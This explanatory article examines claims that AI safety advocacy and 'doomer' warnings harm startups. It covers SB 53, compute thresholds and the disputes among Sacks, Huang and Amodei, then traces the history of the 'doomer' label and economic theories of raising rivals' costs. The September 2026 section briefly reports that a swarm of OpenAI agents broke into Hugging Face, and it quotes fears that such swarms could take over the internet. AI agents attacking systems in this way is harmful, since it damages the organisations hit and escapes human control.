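# Do AI safety advocates harm startups? The competitiveness argument and the "doomer" label

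## The claim that caution harms AI startups, and the reply

AI safety advocates argue in public for precautions against severe harm from artificial intelligence. Some run or work at AI companies, and others have no tie to the industry. They worry most about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many give a p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Opponents tend to call them "doomers", a mostly pejorative label.

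A number of investors, chip makers and government officials hold that AI safety advocates do economic damage because their warnings of catastrophe slow or kill young AI companies, chiefly by leading to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Advocates answer that well-drawn rules spare small firms, and that caution protects customers, public trust and the companies themselves. Whether the warnings are true is a separate question. Someone with a high p(doom) could think precautions are justified even if they seriously harm startups, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary could still find that the resulting rules have hurt nobody.

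### The charge

The best-known version of the charge came in October 2025, in response to a speech on optimism and fear by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the text, published on 13 October in *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) wrote that something complex goes on inside AI systems which nobody can fully explain or predict, and called this "inherently very scary". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

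Regulatory capture is when rules are shaped to serve the firms they regulate, often by keeping competitors out. It works through compliance costs, which are the money, staff time and delay involved in meeting a rule. When these costs are about the same for every firm, they weigh more on a company with ten employees than on one with ten thousand. So Sacks was claiming both that Anthropic frightens people to get rules and that those rules hurt startups. Either claim could be true without the other. In his two sentences, he didn't name a startup that had been hurt or quantify the harm.

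Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, raised the same suspicion in January 2026 on the podcast *No Priors*. He complained that well-respected people had "painted a doomer narrative" and asked why they were talking to governments "to create regulations to suffocate startups", TweakTown reported. He was less sure of the motive than Sacks. When co-host Elad Gil asked whether the aim was regulatory capture, Huang said he did not know, according to PC Gamer. He also granted that the people he was criticising say "a lot of very sensible things", though Landymore noted in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI* that he gave no example.

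Some startup founders and funders make the argument too. Garry Tan, who heads the startup accelerator Y Combinator, contends that alarm about AI helps big firms. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of Argil, an AI video startup that Y Combinator backs, argued that rules aimed only at laboratories that can afford large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out. His remarks appeared in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan piece. Le Pogam runs the sort of company that the argument is about, but he was predicting the effect of future rules and described no cost that Argil had already borne.

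### The reply

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that the quarrel apparently grew out of SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the end of September 2025. The law imposes transparency requirements on AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. Clark compared such requirements to food labels, and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

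A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. The $500 million cutoff is a size threshold, a level of revenue, spending or computing power below which a rule does not apply. Amodei added that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups, so harming them would make no sense for the company.

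This reply is strong on SB 53. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, a startup with $5 million in revenue has no obligations under a law whose threshold is $500 million. The reply is weaker on what the advocacy might lead to, which had become the focus of the argument by August 2026. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said that a federal AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where motorists queue for licences. He predicted that models would wait in long lines for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China.

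In the *Fortune* article *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. He cited computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and noted that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He conceded that regulation somewhat limits their number and that big chains probably comply more easily. He added that regulation is not the main reason car making is concentrated.

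Kahn's comparison shows that safety regulation need not kill an industry, but it is much weaker evidence about startups, because a count of the restaurants now open leaves out those that never opened. Sacks's comparison fits SB 53 poorly, because the law makes companies publish their safety protocols but doesn't make them queue for approval. It fits later proposals better. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that at the end of November 2026 Amodei asked Congress for mandatory testing and for a power to block the training or use of a model in some circumstances. An approval regime adds delay as well as paperwork, and delay is especially hard on a startup with only a year's cash in the bank.

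In the August exchange, Amodei also said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks replied in October by criticizing the threshold in a safety bill that was circulating in Congress and that he described as Anthropic's work. The bill would treat as "frontier" any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced his post, in which he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

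Sacks asserts that Anthropic wrote the bill. But his concession narrows the dispute considerably. Both men say small companies should be exempt. They disagree about where the cutoff should be and whether it will remain appropriate as ordinary startups use more computing power.

### Law, fear and caution inside the company

People in this debate make at least three different causal claims about "harm", and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

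Sacks and Huang stress harm through law, in which advocates warn, legislators act, and startups pay to comply. For this to happen, the advocacy must have brought about the rule, the rule must bind the startup, and the cost must be large enough to matter. The effect also depends on which advocate and which proposal is involved, since a disclosure law would affect a startup very differently from a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026, had called for a pause in frontier development as an absolute minimum. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has long warned about AI risk, criticizes Amodei from a more cautious position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts a good outcome without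 arguing for it.

Even if it leads to no law, fear of AI could hurt startups by putting off investors, customers or recruits. Huang also made this claim, saying in remarks carried by TechSpot that relentless pessimism was "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. The investor Gavin Baker told the *All-In* podcast in August 2026 that Amodei's statements were feeding the public's dislike of AI and local opposition to data centres, which made business harder for AI companies. Amodei replied that the dislike came from "a crisis of trust" and from the industry's failure so far to deliver its large promises. Caution may help companies recruit. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic hired came because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that rivals grew interested in the practice once candidates told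 them this. However, he has an interest in making this claim, and Anthropic's applicants are not a representative sample of AI engineers.

The last way caution could harm a startup is through the company's own decisions. A firm that tests longer, withholds a product or turns away a customer loses speed, performance or sales by making its system safer, a loss that people in the field call a safety tax. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line highlighted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Sacks does not object to this kind of caution. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the two companies to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for anything in return, and that he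 wanted product liability, rather than an approval regime, to keep companies in check.

Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on future models, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. A company that waits alone falls behind, so a sincerely cautious firm has a reason to want a law that makes its rivals wait too. A firm that merely wants to hold its lead has the same reason, so an observer can't tell from the request alone which kind of firm is asking.

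### Four kinds of young company

The word "startup" also needs clarifying, because a young AI company can quickly become a large one. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, and some of them are young. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei said Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. A company growing at that pace would not stay below a $500 million exemption threshold for long, so a new laboratory that hopes to catch up with Anthropic has to plan for the rules that apply above it.

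Most young AI companies are application startups, which build products on models that others have trained. Their revenue rarely comes near $500 million. Rules affect them indirectly, through the price and availability of the models they rent, or when they modify a model. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes Sacks's argument that under a 10²⁵ threshold, a startup that fine-tunes an open model of that size (trains it a little further for its own purpose) "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". That was his interpretation of a draft, and a sentence in the bill could settle the question either way.

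Open-weight developers release a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run. They cannot recall the model afterwards or watch what people do with it, so they may be unable to meet a duty to monitor users that a company selling access through its own servers could meet. Amodei says he favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. His remark that startups are among Anthropic's best customers does not address these developers' concerns, because they give away a substitute for Claude rather than pay to use it.

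Firms that sell testing or assurance stand to gain from the rules that other startups fear. Amodei's November proposal would have government agencies or licensed third parties carry out the mandatory tests. If third parties did the work, the law would create paying customers for testing startups, which otherwise have to persuade developers to buy. The same law could therefore burden a young frontier laboratory, leave a maker of legal software unaffected and bring business to a testing company, so saying that it "harms startups" would lump together harms to some startups and benefits to others.

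### What would count as harm

For a young company, competitiveness can mean surviving, raising money, growing, or taking market share from rivals. A rule might affect these differently, for example by reducing the number of new entrants while raising the revenue of the companies that remain. Sacks often means the competitiveness of countries instead. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reported his view that an "FDA for AI" could cause the United States to lose its lead, which he put at six to nine months. But a rule could slow American frontier laboratories relative to Chinese ones without harming American application startups.

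By any of these measures, a company is harmed if it does worse than it would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent the morning it announced that it would delay training its next model. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but the index provider MSCI was also adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy it. The Tech Trenches post, though hostile to Anthropic, leaves open how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

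Critics of safety law also often make the mistake of comparing it with an absence of government interference. In June 2026, with no statute in place, a Commerce Department directive cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, after what it says was about 90 minutes' warning, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Any startup whose product ran on those models lost access to them that day. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing *Politico*, notes that AI executives who had backed the administration's deregulation soon called its improvised measures worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

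The kinds of evidence in this dispute have different limits. Economists can use theory to work out when a rule should favour large firms over small ones, but not how big the effect is in AI. Earlier precautionary rules in other industries provide the closest thing to an experiment, because researchers can compare firms that fell under a rule with similar firms that did not. How closely those industries resemble AI is a matter of judgement. Readers can check predictions about AI bills against what happened, except when a bill never became law. Company cases show how caution cost or saved a particular firm money, though people tend to remember the dramatic ones. Investment totals show whether money kept coming, but not how much more might have come. Surveys record founders' expectations and feelings, and founders have an incentive to complain when asked about regulation.

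## How "doomer" became a word for people worried about AI

The word "doomer" is much older than the argument about AI startups. Merriam-Webster's unabridged dictionary lists two early senses. One is a person who pronounces a legal sentence, such as a judge, because "doom" first meant a statute or a judgment. The other is someone who foretells misfortune, for instance by reading omens. Neither implies that the person has given up hope, an implication that came later from the internet.

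### From oil forums to memes

In the 2000s, people who expected oil shortages to make industrial society collapse gathered on "peak oil" forums, and some called themselves doomers. One of them, a Canadian named Paul Chefurka, urged readers of his website to eat lower on the food chain, refit their homes for the collapse and think about not having children. Others were more cheerful, such as Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for fellow doomers and told them to "adopt a positive attitude". People outside the forums already used the word as a put-down. Wiktionary's *doomer* entry quotes the environmental writer David Holmgren, who noted in 2009 that people who warned of famine and war had to put up with the label "Malthusian or just 'doomer'".

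A different doomer appeared in September 2018 on the message board 4chan, where users were drawing mocking cartoons of social types and naming them after "boomer". This one was a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had "simply stopped trying". Commentators soon used the word in debates about climate change too, especially after Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* in 2019 that people should stop pretending they could avert a climate catastrophe. In that debate a doomer thinks it is too late to act, and many who use the word as a criticism are themselves alarmed about warming. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomist" writing because he thought it led to the same inaction as denial.

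In arguments about AI, people called "doomers" mostly want governments or companies to act at once. That is nearly the opposite of the doomer in the internet cartoon, a man in a beanie who has given up hope, but readers who know the cartoon may still picture him.

### The first uses about AI

It is unclear who first called an AI pessimist a doomer. The word could have come from the meme, but people worried about AI also used the word "doom" themselves. The earliest known use of "P(doom)" is probably a comment that a programmer, Tim Tyler, left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI risk. Anyone who knew that term could have turned "doom" into "doomer", and several people may have done so independently.

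"Doomer" plausibly came into regular use for people worried about AI around 2022. In June of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and people began to argue about his pessimism itself. Evidence from the general press starts a little later, with Matteo Wong's article "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", published in *The Atlantic* on 2 June 2023. Editors don't usually put a word in a headline unless they expect readers to understand it, so people must already have been using the word online, but the headline doesn't show whether they had been doing so for months or years.

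Wong's article came three days after the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk. The statement is one sentence of 22 words. Its signatories called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a statement of this length. The published statement contains no probability of extinction and no policy proposals, so people who agreed on little else could sign it.

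Some newspapers suspected that the companies wanted publicity or favourable regulation. Other critics thought the subject was a distraction. Human Rights Watch and others wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent too.

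### What the label can mean

People who call someone a "doomer" about AI may be referring to any of three beliefs. The mildest is that an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. Everyone who signed the Statement on AI Risk holds at least roughly this view, including executives of companies that build AI. A much stronger belief is that catastrophe is highly probable but still worth trying to avert. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI are the best-known people who hold it. The third is that catastrophe is inevitable and effort is pointless, which is what "doomer" means in the climate debate, but hardly anyone in the AI debate believes this.

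The word "doom" can cause confusion because in ordinary English it can mean either a disaster or a fate that nobody can escape. In p(doom), it means only the disaster. A few people also use "AI doomer" for someone who thinks AI will put artists out of work, or even for someone who thinks AI will never achieve much.

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, suggested replacing "doomer" with names for ranges of p(doom). His names refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people can. Each example in the table is a person who has published an estimate in that range.

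| Bensinger's name | p(doom) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | below 2% | Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta: below 0.01% (2024) |
| AGI-wary | about 2–20% | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain: 12% (2025) |
| AGI-alarmed | about 20–80% | Paul Christiano, former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute: 50% (2023) |
| AGI-grim | above 80% | Eliezer Yudkowsky: above 95% |

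The bands are clearer than "doomer", but where someone falls depends on what they count as doom. Christiano's 50 per cent is his estimate of the chance that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of human extinction at about 20 per cent, which would place him on the border of the AGI-wary band. Hinton gives 10 to 20 per cent after considering other people's opinions and more than 50 per cent based on his own impression, so he fits in two bands.

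In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, and a mean of 14.4 per cent, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power within a century. The median respondent is AGI-wary on Bensinger's scale. In its mildest sense, "doomer" therefore describes a very ordinary opinion among AI researchers, but if it means sharing Yudkowsky's position, it describes only a small minority of them.

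Bensinger also wanted separate names for opinions about whether and when to build AGI, since these don't follow from a person's p(doom). Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent in September 2025 and runs a company that trains frontier models, while Yudkowsky wants an international halt. Journalists have often conflated the two questions. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) said that a high p(doom) "means you're a doomer", and added that doomers think AI is developing too fast and recklessly, which is a judgement about how companies behave rather than a forecast.

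Bensinger's terms did not catch on. "AI pessimist", another suggestion, also fits Gebru, who is very critical of AI and just as critical of people who predict extinction. Some people have accepted "doomer" for lack of a better word, and a few use it of themselves. *The Education of a Doomer* is about a change of mind rather than a fixed temperament. It describes an earlier hope that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, would prove to be a normal engineering problem.

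### Decels, accelerationists and Hoffman's four camps

"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is an insult for anyone who wants to slow technology down. It refers to the policy a person supports, while "doomer" refers to a prediction. Someone who wants to slow AI to protect jobs, for example, might be called a decel without having any particular view about extinction. "Safetyist" is a milder word for someone who puts safety first, and opponents use it more than the people it describes do.

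Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, popularised "decel". Their online movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, took shape on Twitter in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and has funded a good deal of AI safety research. The best-known e/acc account, "Beff Jezos", belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a computing-hardware startup. *Forbes* identified him in December 2023.

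By then the movement had a powerful ally in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas of a campaign against technology. Trust and safety is the name many internet companies give to the staff who deal with abuse and fraud. The list therefore groups people with a p(doom) of 95 per cent with people who remove scams from a marketplace, although these are quite different matters for a startup, which probably employs people to do the second job.

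Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, offered a less hostile set of labels in *Superagency*, a 2025 book he wrote with Greg Beato. Doomers fear that superintelligent AI may destroy humanity. Gloomers think this fear distracts from nearer harms such as job losses, disinformation and bias, and want strict rules against those. Gebru is closer to this group than to the doomers. Zoomers expect the benefits to far outweigh the harms and want developers to be free to build without asking permission. Bloomers are optimists who think society should steer AI by giving many people access to it and learning from what happens. Hoffman counts himself a bloomer. His labels separate people who fear extinction from people who fear bias, a distinction often lost when "doomer" is used alone. They have no obvious place for someone like Amodei, who expects enormous benefits and puts the chance of disaster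 at one in four.

### From the technology press to the White House

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days. Many journalists explained the crisis as a fight between doomers and accelerationists, which brought the vocabulary to readers who had never visited LessWrong. *The New York Times* introduced p(doom) on 6 December as a "grim new A.I. metric", and Business Insider explained it the next day. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of the week of the crisis, had put his own p(doom) at anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent.

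The word then entered arguments about legislation. Merriam-Webster illustrates current usage with a January 2025 *Ars Technica* article by Benj Edwards about a Californian AI bill. Edwards attributed the label to others, writing that prominent figures "that critics labeled as 'AI doomers'" backed the bill. He explained the term as meaning people who feared the uncontrolled progress of machine intelligence. That definition doesn't specify how likely they must think a catastrophe is, so it would cover most signatories of the 2023 statement.

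American officials took up the theme in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, though he did not use the word "doomer". Sacks, then still at the White House, used it freely. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models were close in ability, whereas in those narratives one model would improve itself and leave all others behind. That is a fair objection to forecasts of a sudden runaway by a single company. But many of the people Sacks had in mind think several companies could reach dangerous systems at about the same time, and his objection does not address that view. He also uses the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for what he describes as a well-funded network behind the warnings.

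### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030, and that executives tone this down in public but admit to fear in private. He denied that it was a marketing stunt.

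Coxon called himself optimistic about coordination, because he thought "warning shots" had made an agreement between American laboratories more likely. His example was the cyberattack of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's well-known resignation from OpenAI had drawn.

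Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic and had no plans to resign, replied that Coxon was right about what people at the company believed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan "to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised this more broadly, as an admission that Anthropic has no plan yet. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low and was worried about systems that might emerge once AI improves itself.

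Officials started to push back within days. By 11 September, a senior Pentagon official was disputing the rising fears, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). The next day, Amodei published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". According to paddo, Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

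Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's concerns the same day. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Altman told *Fortune* he would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Such a delay is a sacrifice for the company, so it is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than a post on X.

President Trump first responded from his golf resort in Ireland on Sunday 13 September, blaming unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. On Monday he went much further, posting that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He called himself the "Hoax Buster". That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (Financial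 Express, 2026) quotes Trump telling Huang that "the robots will not be taking over".

In one post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly enforced, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking rules that it would profit from. The same rule could hardly both bankrupt a company and enrich it, so the two men, though on the same side, disagreed about whom strict regulation would hurt.

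In the quoted posts, Trump writes about hoaxes, conspiracy theorists and traitors, but the phrase "AI doomers" comes from the reporters. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, described the posts as part of a "war on AI doomers" that had turned on AI leaders urging restraint. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, wrote that Trump had "bashed" AI doomers. Neither reporter put the word in quotation marks or attributed it to critics, as Edwards had done twenty months earlier. It had become ordinary newsroom shorthand, and it now included the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies.

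Officials also called their opponents effective altruists. Early that week the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner confirms part of the connection between AI safety and effective altruism. Organisations linked to the movement have funded AI safety work for years, and one of them reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, and the movement's earlier causes included malaria prevention and the welfare of farm animals. "Effective altruist" is even less accurate than "doomer"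 as a name for everyone who wants AI to slow down, because it also gets their affiliations wrong.

On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Some on the left disliked them too. On 23 September, the left-wing magazine *The Nation* published *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026). The article's summary used "AI doomerism" as a plain description and described the movement's other excesses as far worse.

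It is unclear whether officials kept saying "doomer" as often during the rest of 2026. In October and November they argued with Anthropic mainly about computing thresholds and mandatory tests, which people can dispute without using the word. Researchers kept publishing p(doom) estimates. On 15 October Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, put his at 50 per cent, assuming someone builds superintelligence. On 27 October the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his between 5 and 50 per cent, a range that spans both the AGI-wary and AGI-alarmed categories.

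## Economic theory: when caution weakens a young company and when it helps

A compliance cost that is the same for every firm takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest firms, regardless of the motives behind the rule. If a safety rule costs $1 million a year, a company with annual sales of $2 million spends half its revenue on compliance, while a company with sales of $2 billion spends 0.05%. A cost that rises with sales, such as a check on each new customer, puts small firms at less of a disadvantage.

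The economist Sam Peltzman thinks that even rules that do good overall can have this side effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large established firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, imposed high administrative costs, and many smaller banks left the market.

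Delay affects a startup differently than a fee does. A startup usually pays salaries with its investors' money until its product sells, so every month of waiting brings it closer to shutting down. An established firm can pay its staff from sales of other products.

A delayed firm may also lose the advantage of being first, though economists disagree about how much that is worth. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says an early company can gain patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and first claim on scarce chips, data and researchers. It adds that a later company can copy the leader's research and enter when the market and the law are clearer. Some studies it cites conclude that the advantages of entering later are often larger. A startup that runs out of money while it waits can't benefit from them.

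Firms may also hold back before any rule exists if they can't tell what a court or regulator will later demand. Gans (2024), a study of how fast society should adopt AI, cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell after it became possible that liability law would be extended. A clear rule could be easier on startups than a long debate over what it will be.

### Raising rivals' costs

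A large firm might welcome an expensive rule because it hurts competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals fail and hopes to recover the money afterwards. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if they all survive, because they produce less or charge more. It may also spend little, as in Salop and Scheffman's example of a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the large firm almost nothing.

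In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow. When each extra unit costs the small firms more to make, they make fewer, and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. The tactic fails if customers would rather go without the product than pay more, because then the price can't rise far enough. An AI developer would face a similar problem if its customers could easily switch to a free open-weight model that the rule didn't affect.

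Many safety rules fit this model badly, because a safety protocol costs the same to write whether a firm serves ten customers or ten thousand. Such a rule doesn't make the next sale more expensive, so a small firm that stays open has no reason to sell less. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, show that the closure of rivals alone can make the tactic profitable for a large firm, even when its own costs rise as much as everyone else's.

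Suppose, for example, that a single firm in a market would make $36 million a year before fixed costs, two firms would make $16 million each, and three would make $9 million each. If each firm has fixed costs of $10 million a year, the market can support two firms, each with a profit of $6 million. A new rule then raises fixed costs to $17 million. If both firms stayed, each would lose $1 million a year, so one leaves, and the other's profit rises to $19 million, more than triple what it was, even though its costs are $7 million higher.

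The survivor doesn't have to be the more efficient firm, but everyone has to expect it to stay. Hviid and Olczak argue that pressing for the higher cost creates that expectation, because a firm that planned to leave would have no reason to press for it. Customers are worse off because they face a monopoly.

This is a serious argument against a uniform compliance cost, because a large AI company could have a selfish reason to support one. But the calculation leaves out the rule's benefits. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that if a measure makes people want the product more, customers may be better off even at a higher price.

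### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

A firm can use a rule in this way only if a government adopts it. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation generally "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, though people now associate it with him.

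ProMarket (2021) explains the reasoning, which Stigler took partly from the economist Mancur Olson. Lobbying takes money and effort. A few producers with a lot at stake can organise to share both, while millions of consumers, each of whom loses a little, mostly don't notice. By the same reasoning, a handful of frontier developers should find it easier to organise than thousands of application startups. But an investor with stakes in hundreds of startups also has a lot to lose, and can lobby on their behalf.

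A second article on ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims", and gives his line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example. Stigler did acknowledge that governments sometimes impose rules on an unwilling industry. His theory is a good reason to ask who gains from an AI law, but answering that question requires examining the law itself.

The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that businesses often want protection through regulation more than they want relief from it. His examples range from thirteenth-century London weavers, who got a clause about cloth into Magna Carta, to airline executives who missed regulated fares. He wrote that a well-made rule can serve such aims while citizens believe it exists only for the public good (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

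The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, as Kiesling explains in *The Continuing Relevance of the Bootlegger-And-Baptist Model*. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because legal sellers had to close. The two groups didn't have to like each other or even talk. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

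In June 2023, four months before his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He said on a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", as reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). The Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competition. He thinks the bootleggers nearly always win, even when the Baptists are right, because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are cynical.

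His evidence is Dodd-Frank. He writes that reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the effort and are now much larger. Peltzman's account of small banks leaving the market supports part of this. But the big banks' growth doesn't show that the law caused it, because nobody knows how large they would have become without the law.

The comparison with bootleggers is also loose. A bootlegger profits from a law by breaking it, while a frontier developer would have to pay to comply with the AI law it supported. The developer gains only if the law costs its rivals relatively more or drives some of them out, as in the models above. If the law exempts small companies, most of that gain disappears.

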